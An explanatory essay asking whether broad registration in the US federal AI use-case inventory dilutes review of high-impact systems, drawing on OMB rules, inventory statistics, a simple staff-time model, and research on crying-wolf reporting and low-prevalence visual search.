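# Does broad AI registration dilute scrutiny of the few high-risk systems?

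## What is AI registration, and who checks what is registered?

AI registration requires organisations to report the AI they use to an official list, called a register or an inventory. The list goes to an overseer, the public, or both. A broad register covers every use of AI, from a facial-recognition app to a tool that sorts email, while a narrow one covers only the systems that somebody has already judged high-risk. With a narrow register, the owner of a system often makes that judgement before any outsider has heard of the system. The owner may still make it with a broad register, but the system is listed either way, so an outsider can disagree.

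Most AI is mundane, so most entries in a broad register are too. The practical question is whether the time people put into those entries takes away from checking the few high-risk systems or is needed to find them. The US federal government is a good place to study this because it keeps a broad register of its own AI and publishes both the entries and the rules.

### The federal inventory

The inventory dates from December 2020, when President Trump's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) required civilian agencies to list their AI use cases every year and publish the list as far as the law allowed. A use case is one specific purpose for which an agency uses AI, so a single model can have many use cases. The order also made each agency responsible for assessing its own existing AI against a set of principles, then either planning to fix whatever fell short or retiring it.

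US Congress' *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) made the inventory a legal requirement for five years, until around the start of 2028. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, sets the detailed rules. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), issued the current ones in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21, which replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration.

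Much government AI is never listed. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and AI inside national security systems are exempt. Most basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it aims to produce a tool for the agency or already influences decisions about individuals. Agencies may leave an entry out of the public version if the law protects the information, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) does not allow them to do so to avoid embarrassment.

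For everything else, OMB tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when in doubt. Its one concession to volume is to let agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents, generating code and unlocking phones by face, because it considers requiring an entry for each instance "impracticable". Even so, the 2025 inventory listed about 3,600 use cases, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

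An entry has up to 32 fields. Twenty-three can apply to any use case and cover details such as its name, its stage of development, the problem it addresses, what it outputs, who built it, what data went into it, and whether it involves personal information. The other nine concern safeguards, and agencies must complete them only for uses that are both fully deployed and high-impact. Seven of those nine are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it has completed an impact assessment without showing the assessment to anyone.

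Mobile Fortify, for example, is a phone app that immigration agents use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an entry for the app's use by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The entry gives a start date of 20 May 2025 and lists the technology company NEC as a vendor. For details of the training data, it refers readers to a separate entry from Customs and Border Protection, which owns the underlying models. Under "pre-deployment testing", the entry lists testing as in progress, although the app is already in use.

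### Which uses count as high-impact

M-25-21 requires some things of agencies however risky their AI is, such as a public compliance plan and a policy on generative AI. Its minimum safeguards for particular systems, though, apply only to AI with the label "high-impact". The label covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for what an agency decides or does, if the result is binding or has legal, material or other significant consequences for any of the following:

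- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

The memorandum does not define "principal basis", although the test for high-impact AI depends heavily on that term. Vought does specify that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But AI can also be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact. If an agency uses a model to score loan applicants and officials nearly always follow the score, that use is high-impact on any natural reading. A model that only extracts addresses from the application forms probably isn't. Many real tools fall between these two examples, and some analysts think the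 test excludes too many of them.

To limit disputes over the definition, the memorandum lists 15 categories of AI that it presumes to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, biometric identification by police, risk assessments of foreign nationals, detection of benefit fraud, hiring and firing in the federal workforce, and work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who passes the explanation to OMB on request. The presumption is weaker than it looks, because the introduction to the list again refers to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision.

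For high-impact uses, agencies must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which covers purpose, data, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. A reviewer from inside the agency who had no part in the development must comment on it, and a named person must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor performance and adverse effects after deployment.
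4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people whom a decision harms a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

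### Who can act on an entry

The chief AI officer has the most direct power. The officer maintains the inventory, tracks the high-impact uses, and can at any time overrule a colleague's finding that a use is not high-impact. The officer also has to promote AI across the agency, which is an awkward combination. Large agencies also have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary and made up of officials from security, budget, legal, privacy and civil rights offices. The board could review any entry, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to go through the inventory.

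OMB receives the inventories, including entries the public never sees. It can ask for the reasoning behind a determination, and agencies must report every waiver to it within 30 days. In its instructions, however, OMB promises only to work with agencies to check the form of their submissions against the required data fields. The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) describes a deeper review that year, in which OMB examined agencies' requests for more time to put safeguards in place, including their reasons for the delay, their interim precautions and the services that might stop if the AI went offline.

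Auditors can question managers and look for systems missing from the inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) describes an inspector general's report on the Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms. The inspector general singled out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the agency's inventory and which the inspector general believed was high-impact. Managers disagreed. The agency accepted all six of the report's recommendations, but auditors can generally do little more than recommend. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has examined inventories across the government and found incomplete entries.

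Congress can change the law or withhold money. Individual members mostly write letters, which agencies can ignore. In September 2025 senators asked ICE about its Mobile Fortify app and requested answers by 2 October. Senator Markey's office later released a second letter, in which senators complained that ICE had still not replied and again demanded that it stop using the app.

Journalists and outside researchers have no formal power, but they have done much of the visible work with the entries. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* explains that the inventory settled whose technology the app ran on. An earlier edition revealed that the FBI was using Amazon's Rekognition image-analysis software, and FedScoop noted that this use was missing from the Justice Department's list a year later. Readers can also compare versions. When DHS revised its inventory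 in July 2026, FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January version had described it as not yet deployed.

A fair number of people could act on an entry, but nobody outside the agency has to act on an ordinary one. The rules do require a review of high-impact entries, but the reviewer works inside the agency and comments on the impact assessment. The inventory records only whether that review has happened. Mobile Fortify had been in use for eight months when DHS listed it in January 2026. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), ICE had not finished the impact assessment and had no appeal process or adequate fail-safe. The entry showed publicly that the checks were unfinished,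 but it did not by itself show a breach, because the April deadline was still two months away.

### What a longer list costs, and the two claims

A longer list can add work at three stages: filling in each entry, taking a quick first look at it (screening) to decide whether the system needs a full review, and fully reviewing the systems that do. A full review means examining the tests, reading the documents, and finding out whether the safeguards work.

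The work of filling in, screening and fully reviewing entries grows at different rates. In a list of 3,600 entries, 432 would be high-impact if the share were 12%, about the federal share in 2025. Using invented but plausible numbers, suppose an entry takes two hours to fill in and ten minutes to screen, and a full review takes 40 hours. Filling in the list then takes 7,200 hours, screening takes 600, and full review of the high-impact uses takes 17,280. Another 1,000 harmless entries would add 2,000 hours of form-filling and about 170 hours of screening, but no full review, provided that screening sorts them correctly.

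Broad registration dilutes scrutiny if adding low-risk entries reduces the scrutiny each high-risk system gets, with the number of high-risk systems and total staff time unchanged. This could happen because form-filling and screening take hours that would have gone to full review, or because people who read hundreds of dull entries start to miss the alarming ones. A staff shortage alone is not dilution, since a short list can also overwhelm a small office, but a shortage would make dilution a real problem. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, October 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT official making the claim in its title. The official was talking about human involvement in AI, which is a different task from reading inventories, but an agency that cannot staff the first is unlikely to have time for the second.

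Whether broad registration dilutes scrutiny depends largely on whether the same people register systems and review the dangerous ones. If programme offices fill in the forms and a separate team does the reviews, 1,000 extra entries add very little to that team's work. However, M-25-21 makes one official, the chief AI officer, responsible for both the inventory and the safeguards. How much the inventory takes time away from the safeguards will vary with the size of that official's staff.

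The argument for broad registration is that reviewers cannot prioritise a system that nobody has listed. Shortening the list saves time only if whoever shortens it already knows which systems are dangerous, which the list was supposed to help find out. The managers of the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot, for example, did not think it was high-impact, so under a narrow register they would have had no reason to report it.

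The rival claim is false if it means that a broad register is the only way to find such systems. The inspector general drew attention to the pilot even though it was missing from the inventory, and the news site 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify before DHS listed it. It is much harder to dismiss the weaker claim that auditors and reporters find some unlisted systems, usually the conspicuous ones, but nobody knows how many they miss. That claim is also compatible with dilution, because a long list might both reveal more dangerous systems and leave less time to check each one.

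### Two meanings of high-risk

"High-risk" can mean two things here. In the federal rules, it depends on whether the AI's output drives decisions that affect people's rights or safety. A fairly simple statistical model can be high-impact if it helps to decide who stays in detention. One possible example is ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely a person was to abscond. Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security’s AI inventory* used the inventory to criticise the score, which ICE has since retired.

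The other meaning of "high-risk" concerns what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. An office that uses a very powerful model to tidy its prose has a low-risk use case but possibly a high-risk model. M-25-21 touches on capability in places, as when it presumes that AI for work with biological agents is high-impact, but even there the label depends on the use. The government has been developing a separate process for advanced models, though Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of its details remain confidential.

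## How many registered systems are high-risk, and what are the rest?

Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 use cases in the 2025 US federal AI inventory (12.3%) as high-impact, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Brookings. In 2024 they labelled 351 of 2,133 (16.5%) as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", the Biden administration's terms for roughly the same thing. The number of high-risk entries rose by 94, but their share fell because the inventory also gained nearly 1,400 entries without such a label.

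A change of definition probably explains some of the fall. The Biden-era labels covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, an easier test to meet than "principal basis". Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that agencies had kept the label on 85% of those that had it in 2024. If agencies dropped it at the same rate among the unmatched entries, about 50 entries lost it in total, which would account for roughly a third of the fall. The stricter test may also have kept the label off some new entries, but we can't tell how many by comparing the two years.

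### Why the published totals differ

Some articles, including Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, say the inventory grew by 105% in 2025, while Brookings puts the growth at 69%. The figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024. An archived copy of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) shows 1,757 entries from 37 agencies on 17 December, 227 of them with a risk label. It did not include the departments of Justice, Transportation and Education or the National Credit Union Administration. Their 376 entries brought the total to 2,133 in the 23 January version, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

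The missing entries affect the share more than the total, because Justice alone added 124 high-risk ones. Before the missing entries were added, the share was 12.9%, and the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), reported it as approximately 13% in *AI in Action*. Anyone who compares 2025 with that first count will wrongly conclude that the share hardly changed. There is no comparable share for 2023, when agencies did not yet have to report these risk labels. The 2023 list had 710 entries, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024).

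Sources also give different counts of the agencies that took part in 2025. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted something, while Brookings counts 41 with individual entries. The other 15 probably reported only everyday tools, as the US International Trade Commission did. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists 11 common uses, such as summarising reports and booking travel, and no individual entries.

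The 2025 figures seem to be the latest for the whole government. As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published guidance or totals for a 2026 inventory. Unpublished guidance may exist, since OMB circulated the 2025 guidance inside government before the public saw it, as FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* describes. NASA's *AI Inventory* page mentions a submission "for 2026", but this may well mean the 2025 inventory, which agencies had to publish in January 2026.

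### Which agencies hold the high-impact entries

AI Analytics' website *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilt the 2025 figures from OMB's data file and breaks them down by agency. The table shows them beside OMB's 2024 figures.

| Agency | Entries, 2024 | High-risk, 2024 | Entries, 2025 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 229 | 145 | 367 | 215 |
| Justice | 240 | 124 | 314 | 114 |
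| Homeland Security | 183 | 34 | 238 | 55 |
| Energy | 79 | 3 | 340 | 29 |
| Social Security Administration | 23 | 9 | 33 | 9 |
| Health and Human Services | 271 | 4 | 447 | 2 |
| NASA | 18 | 0 | 425 | 1 |
| All others | 1,090 | 32 | 1,447 | 20 |
| Total | 2,133 | 351 | 3,611 | 445 |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86% of the high-impact entries, the same share as in 2024, but only a quarter of all entries. An overseer with little time could read the 919 entries from those three departments and see most of the systems that agencies themselves consider high-impact.

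Health and Human Services (HHS) has the longest list but only two high-impact entries, half as many as the year before. FedScoop called the low number eyebrow-raising for a department responsible for public health. The totals don't show whether HHS rarely lets AI drive important decisions or applies the high-impact label sparingly.

The label also covers a wide range of tools. Government Executive's examples from Veterans Affairs include software that summarises clinical data, a security tool that detects unusual network behaviour, and a voice bot for call centres. A reviewer with time for only a few of the 445 would still have to choose which to examine.

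Few people have to deal with the whole list, since each chief AI officer handles only one agency's entries. Brookings calculates that large agencies averaged 211 entries in 2025, midsize ones 48 and small ones five. The 11 small agencies listed 60 use cases in total. If long lists dilute scrutiny, it should happen mainly at the large agencies, at OMB, and among outsiders who try to read everything.

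### What the other entries are for

Science is the most common subject, with 758 entries in AI Analytics' count. Administration has 424, information technology 394, law enforcement 285, and health and medicine 272. Benefits processing has only 56. These figures are rough because agencies left the subject blank for many entries. Administration, information technology, and procurement and finance together make up a quarter of the list. These are the back-office tools people usually mean when they complain about mundane entries.

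Agencies labeled 130 law enforcement entries high-impact, nearly half of their entries on that subject. The subject column is therefore a fairly good first clue to where the risk lies, though it works less well within a single department. Law enforcement makes up about 62% of Justice's deployed uses, but most of what the department is still testing or developing is administrative or technical, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*.

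Many entries describe AI that nobody is using. AI Analytics counts 1,479 use cases still in development or acquisition, 440 in trial, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired. The remaining 338 do not fall clearly into any of these stages. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. That total matches the AI Analytics numbers only if all 338 count as in use.

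On either count, about half of the inventory is AI that agencies have not started using or have stopped using. Retired entries do little to help a reviewer find current dangers, but OMB makes agencies list them for one more year so that readers can see what happened to them. Veterans Affairs alone retired 72 of its 367 entries, MeriTalk reports. Entries in development are more useful because a reviewer can ask about a worrying system's safeguards before anyone relies on it.

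The number of entries also overstates the number of different products. Government Executive found 102 use cases that run on some version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A reviewer who has already examined the product would not need to start over for each one, although the risks could still differ depending on how each office uses it.

### How NASA went from 18 entries to 425

NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the inventory's growth in 2025, but says its use of AI barely changed. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the increase came from "more comprehensive reporting", which included many research and development projects for the first time.

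OMB narrowed its exemption for research in 2025. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had exempted research and development in general, including work to devise new applications. Agencies had to list such a project only if it already influenced decisions about individuals or if they had approved moving it into operations. The 2025 exemption does not cover projects that aim to produce a tool for the agency, and NASA does a lot of that work.

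The 407 additional entries brought NASA's high-impact total from zero to one. Dooren said most of the agency's AI stays in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. NASA had identified three uses as potentially high-impact, but decided after assessing them that they did not meet the criteria.

NASA's new entries also distort the government-wide figures. They made science the most common subject, and they account for about a third of the fall in the high-impact share. That share fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, but with NASA left out of both years it fell from 16.6% to 13.9%. When FedScoop asked whether the overall growth reflected better reporting or more AI, Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, said it was probably both, and also NASA.

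The Department of Energy's list has changed just as erratically. It had 178 entries in 2023 and 79 in 2024, by GAO's count, and then 340 in 2025. Energy attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to a clarification of what counted as research and development. But its high-impact entries rose from 3 to 29 in 2025, an increase of about one for every ten entries added to the list. Some of the 26 additional high-impact entries may be older entries with a new label. Even so, Energy's figures are a reason not to assume that a longer list adds only harmless research.

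A long list can still have gaps. NASA staff use an AI tool called Holy Grail to give flight controllers information, but FedScoop found neither the tool's name nor the name of the platform it runs on in the agency's latest inventory. NASA may have listed the tool under a different description, but an outsider searching for either name would not find it.

### How OMB handles everyday tools

OMB's 2024 guidance had no separate category for common office tools. In 2025 OMB introduced "consolidated" reporting for the 20 everyday uses, which lets an agency report each use once, no matter how many offices have it. The agency certifies to OMB which of the 20 it has and publishes that list alongside its individual entries.

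The form is very short, with no questions about what information staff put into a tool or what they do with the output. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a small agency that decides disputes over workplace safety penalties, answered yes to five of the 20 uses in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). For each one, it named a product, such as SAP Concur for booking travel, and gave the number of users as 1 to 100.

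Without this arrangement, the inventory could be far longer. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If every office had to write an entry for each way its staff used the chatbot, filling out the forms would take a great deal of time and give reviewers very little information.

Agencies must still list a high-impact use individually, even if it resembles one of the 20. Summarising a long report is an everyday use, for example, but Veterans Affairs has a separate high-impact entry for summarising clinical data. This distinction is sensible because a mistake in a summary of a patient's records could affect their treatment.

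The weakness of the consolidated form is that someone in the agency has to notice when an everyday tool becomes high-impact. Suppose an office buys a chatbot to summarise reports, and its staff later use it to summarise evidence in benefit appeals. Officials who rely on those summaries may be basing decisions on the AI's output, but the form would look the same as before. It also has no field for the underlying model's capabilities.

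Consolidated reporting addresses much of the complaint about email sorters and meeting transcripts. It does much less about the rest of the list, which grew by 69% in the first year of the new system. Research projects and software built for one office's paperwork still need individual entries. Agencies may also list common tools individually, which might explain some of the 102 Copilot entries.

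How much time the remaining entries take to review depends on whether the reviewer trusts the agencies' labels. A reviewer who trusts them can filter the spreadsheet for the 445 high-impact entries in seconds, though many of those entries lack required information about safeguards. A reviewer who suspects that agencies have mislabelled some uses has to look through the other 3,166. At ten minutes each, the invented figure used earlier for screening, that would take one person about 13 weeks. Screening only the 110 entries that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not would take about 18 hours.

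## Do reviewers miss more when they have more to check?

Screening and full review use the same staff hours, so at some point a longer list has to mean fewer reviews. Suppose an office has H hours a year for both and N entries on its register. If screening an entry takes s hours and fully reviewing a system takes d hours, the office has time for this many full reviews:

(H − sN) / d

When an office is short of time, each extra entry takes up s/d of the time for a review, where s is the time needed to screen an entry and d is the time needed for a review. If screening takes half an hour and a review takes 40 hours, 80 harmless entries use up the time for one review. If screening takes four hours, ten entries do.

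### How quick does screening have to be?

This example uses the counts from the 2025 federal inventory, which has 3,611 entries, 445 of them high-impact. The other figures are fictional. In the example, one office reviews the whole inventory. It has 20,000 hours a year (about ten full-time staff), and each full review takes 40 hours. We assume for now that screening always picks out the right 445.

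Now imagine a narrow register, on which owners list only the systems they consider high-risk. They list 60% of the 445, which is 267, and nothing else. The office has nothing to screen and can review all 267 in 10,680 hours. With the broad register, the result depends on how long screening takes:

| Screening time per entry | Total hours of screening | High-risk systems reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 602 | 445 |
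| 30 minutes | 1,806 | 445 |
| 1 hour | 3,611 | 410 |
| 2 hours | 7,222 | 319 |
| 4 hours | 14,444 | 139 |

If screening takes half an hour per entry, the office can review every high-risk system with the broad register, 178 more than with the narrow one. If screening takes four hours, it can review only about 139, roughly half as many as with the narrow register. The office can review the same number of high-risk systems with either register when screening takes about two hours and 35 minutes per entry.

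Two and a half hours is a long time to read a form with 32 fields, many of them multiple choice, but not to check whether the form is right. Screening could take more than four hours if the reviewer has to phone the programme office, wait for someone who knows the system and ask what staff do with its output. The broad register therefore looks much better if reviewers can trust most entries as written.

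Dilution is a much more serious worry for an office of four people than for an office of ten. With 8,000 hours instead of 20,000, and half an hour per entry, the office could review 155 high-risk systems from the broad register and 200 from the narrow one. It would need about 12,500 hours before it could review more high-risk systems from the broad register than from the narrow one.

Even then, the count may mislead, because some high-risk systems are far more dangerous than others. If owners tend to leave their most troubling systems off the narrow register, an office that picks the worst 155 from all 445 may prevent more harm than one that reviews 200 of the 267 that owners volunteered. But the office with 20,000 hours and a narrow register has 9,320 hours left after its reviews, and it might find some of the 178 unlisted systems if it spent that time looking for them.

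### What happens when screening makes mistakes

Real screeners miss some high-risk systems and send some harmless ones for full review. The office in the earlier example, with 20,000 hours and half-hour screening, has time for about 455 reviews. If its screeners catch 90% of the high-risk systems but also flag 10% of the harmless ones, they pass on about 717 entries, of which 317 are harmless. If the office picks from those at random, it reviews only about 254 high-risk systems, slightly fewer than with the narrow register.

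Nearly all of that loss comes from false alarms. If the screeners missed 10% of the high-risk systems but never flagged a harmless one, the office would still review about 400. If they caught every high-risk system but flagged 10% of the harmless ones, it would review about 266. The register has seven harmless entries for every high-risk one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

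A long list can weaken scrutiny even if reviewers overlook nothing, because they may spend their time on harmless entries that looked dangerous. But a competent reviewer would start with the entries that looked worst, and would probably recognize a false alarm within an hour or two and move on.

### When a warning stops being informative

Reviewers could save screening time by relying on owners, who know their systems best, to flag the risky ones. Whether this works depends on what owners gain or lose by flagging a system. The economist Takáts (2006) analyzed these incentives in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government.

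In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and learn whether it looks suspicious, though this signal is sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank was, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government later proves money laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank, but it never fines the bank for reporting an innocent transaction.

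Call the share of transactions that are laundering α, and the probability that the bank's signal is right δ. If the bank reports only suspicious transactions, the probability that a reported one is laundering is:

αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

Suppose that 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the transactions that the signal flags, a reported transaction has a 50% chance of being laundering, and an unreported one has about a 1% chance. If the bank reports every transaction, each has a 10% chance, which the government already knew, so the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

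The government in the model investigates in proportion to the probability of laundering. With these invented numbers, it prosecutes 4.5 times as much laundering when the bank reports selectively. On average, it uncovers the truth about no more transactions, but far more of them are criminal.

A bank might report everything because it fears fines. Takáts finds that a bank doesn't monitor when fines are very low, and that it monitors and reports what looks suspicious when they are moderate. When fines are very high, it reports everything, and society ends up worse off than with no fines at all because the bank pays for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

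The moderate range exists only if filing a report costs enough relative to monitoring. In the example above, monitoring can cost at most 7.2 times as much as filing. If filing costs less than that, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report whatever it sees. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and the bank already has more reason to worry.

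The American figures he collected fit the theory, since reports kept rising after 1999 while prosecutions fell, but a few years of national totals could also fit many other explanations. However, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections in Italy led banks to file more reports, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones.

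The model does not apply to the length of an AI register alone, because a bank's report is an alarm, while an entry on a broad register only records that a system exists. The register's reader also sees much more than a yes or no. The federal equivalent of the alarm is the high-impact label, and these labels can still be informative in a register with 3,166 unlabelled entries.

Labels would stop being informative if agencies put them on everything. Agencies have labeled only 12.3% of entries, and their incentives favor labeling too few. An agency that applies the label must carry out seven minimum practices, but one that wrongly leaves it off faces no fine. That is closer to Takáts's bank with very low fines, which reports too little. If Congress imposed harsh penalties for missing labels, though, agencies might well start to label even their email sorters.

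### Do people overlook what they rarely see?

If reviewers can't rely on the labels, they have to read the unlabelled entries, and very few of those will be dangerous. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since 2005, when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how well people find rare targets in pictures. When they cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same pattern in baggage screening, medical images and driving.

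People miss more because targets are rare, not because a heavy workload tires them. They come to expect no target, so they stop searching sooner and need more evidence before reporting one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

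Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether professionals do better than laboratory volunteers. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists in a hospital's breast-screening service. They added them so slowly that the share of cancers in the radiologists' work rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw were cancers.

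The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible. The share of cancers wasn't the only difference between the two settings, since the radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment. But one would expect them to try harder with what they thought were real patients.

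In an AI register, the share of entries worth finding depends on which entries the reviewer is reading. About one federal entry in eight is high-impact, far more than the share of cancers in a screening clinic, and the recent fall in that share is tiny compared with the drop from 50% to 1% in Wolfe's experiment. But for a reviewer looking for mislabelled uses among the other 3,166 entries, the share is much closer to the clinic's. If agencies had mislabelled 30 of those entries, the reviewer would be looking for just under 1% of them.

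Particular kinds of danger may be rarer still. In a game that asked players to find 78 kinds of illegal item, they spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* quotes Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, as saying that players seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared. Similarly, a reviewer who has seen dozens of facial-recognition tools will recognise the next one, but might miss the only tool on the list that helps to design pathogens.

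Reading a register is very different from reading mammograms, because a register is a spreadsheet that readers can filter, while a radiologist has to look at every mammogram and can't sort them by whether they contain cancer. If a reader of the federal inventory shows only the law enforcement entries, nearly half of them are high-impact, which is about the share at which people in these experiments do well.

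Filtering has a drawback that the X-ray queue doesn't. The radiologists still found 70% of the cancers in the clinic, but a reviewer finds none of the dangerous systems that a filter hides. Filters also depend on complete and correct fields, so they help a great deal with risks that somebody has described accurately but not with an agency's worst omissions.

### Reviewers may flag too much instead

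There is some evidence that people reading a register would make the opposite mistake. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to play members of an ethics board and decide whether to allow 240 proposed studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some of the volunteers. Those volunteers became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while volunteers who kept seeing the same share of unethical proposals didn't change.

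The same thing happened in a simpler version of the task with blue and purple dots, even when the researchers told people to be consistent and paid them for it. The ethics task is much closer to reading a register than a mammogram is, because it involves judging whether something described in writing is acceptable. Its results suggest that a reviewer who has read 300 entries about scheduling software may start to find a mildly odd chatbot alarming.

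Feedback seems to explain much of why people miss rare things in some experiments and see too many of them in others. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 80% or 20% of trials. When Ts were rare, the 106 people who were told after each trial whether they were right missed a larger share of them. The 98 who got no feedback did not miss a larger share, but they raised more false alarms.

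*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes other studies with largely similar results. In searches that resemble real jobs, such as spotting road hazards or abnormal blood cells, removing feedback stopped people from becoming too cautious but didn't reliably make them flag too much. For blood cells, this was true of experts as well as novices.

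A reviewer of AI entries gets almost no feedback on whether their judgments were right, so on this account reviewers shouldn't miss many more dangerous entries as the list grows, although they might raise more false alarms. But it would be overconfident to rely on that, because radiologists in a clinic don't learn at once whether they were right either, and they still missed 30%.

Fewer misses wouldn't necessarily mean better scrutiny. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be chance. With their clinic error rates, the office in the earlier example would review about 150 high-risk systems. With their session rates, it would review about 143, despite missing far fewer when flagging. The mammograms were specially selected, so the exact numbers mean little for AI. But an office that can't review everything it flags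 may not review more high-risk systems by missing fewer of them if it also flags more harmless entries.

Researchers have had trouble fixing the problem. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. The approach tested in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* looks more promising. Researchers asked people to pick the item most like a target every time, whether or not a target was present, and could no longer detect the effect across three experiments with about 40 adults each. A reviewer could similarly name the most worrying entry on each page of a register, though the experiments did not involve reading text.

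### Repeated entries and competing warnings

Some evidence comes from hospitals, where record systems show clinicians alerts about drug interactions and reminders about overdue care. Clinicians dismiss most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined nearly 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years.

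Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more came up in the same visit, but those who saw more patients did not accept fewer, so sheer workload was not the problem. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a further 10% drop. Clinicians also did not simply get used to a reminder over time. Of six new reminders that the researchers could follow, only one got more attention at first and then declined, and it was for flu vaccination, which is seasonal.

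The study compares clinicians who happened to get more or fewer reminders, so unmeasured differences between their patients could explain part of the result. Ancker and colleagues also couldn't tell which dismissals were mistakes and which were correct responses to pointless reminders. Earlier research disagrees about whether volume matters, and they cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

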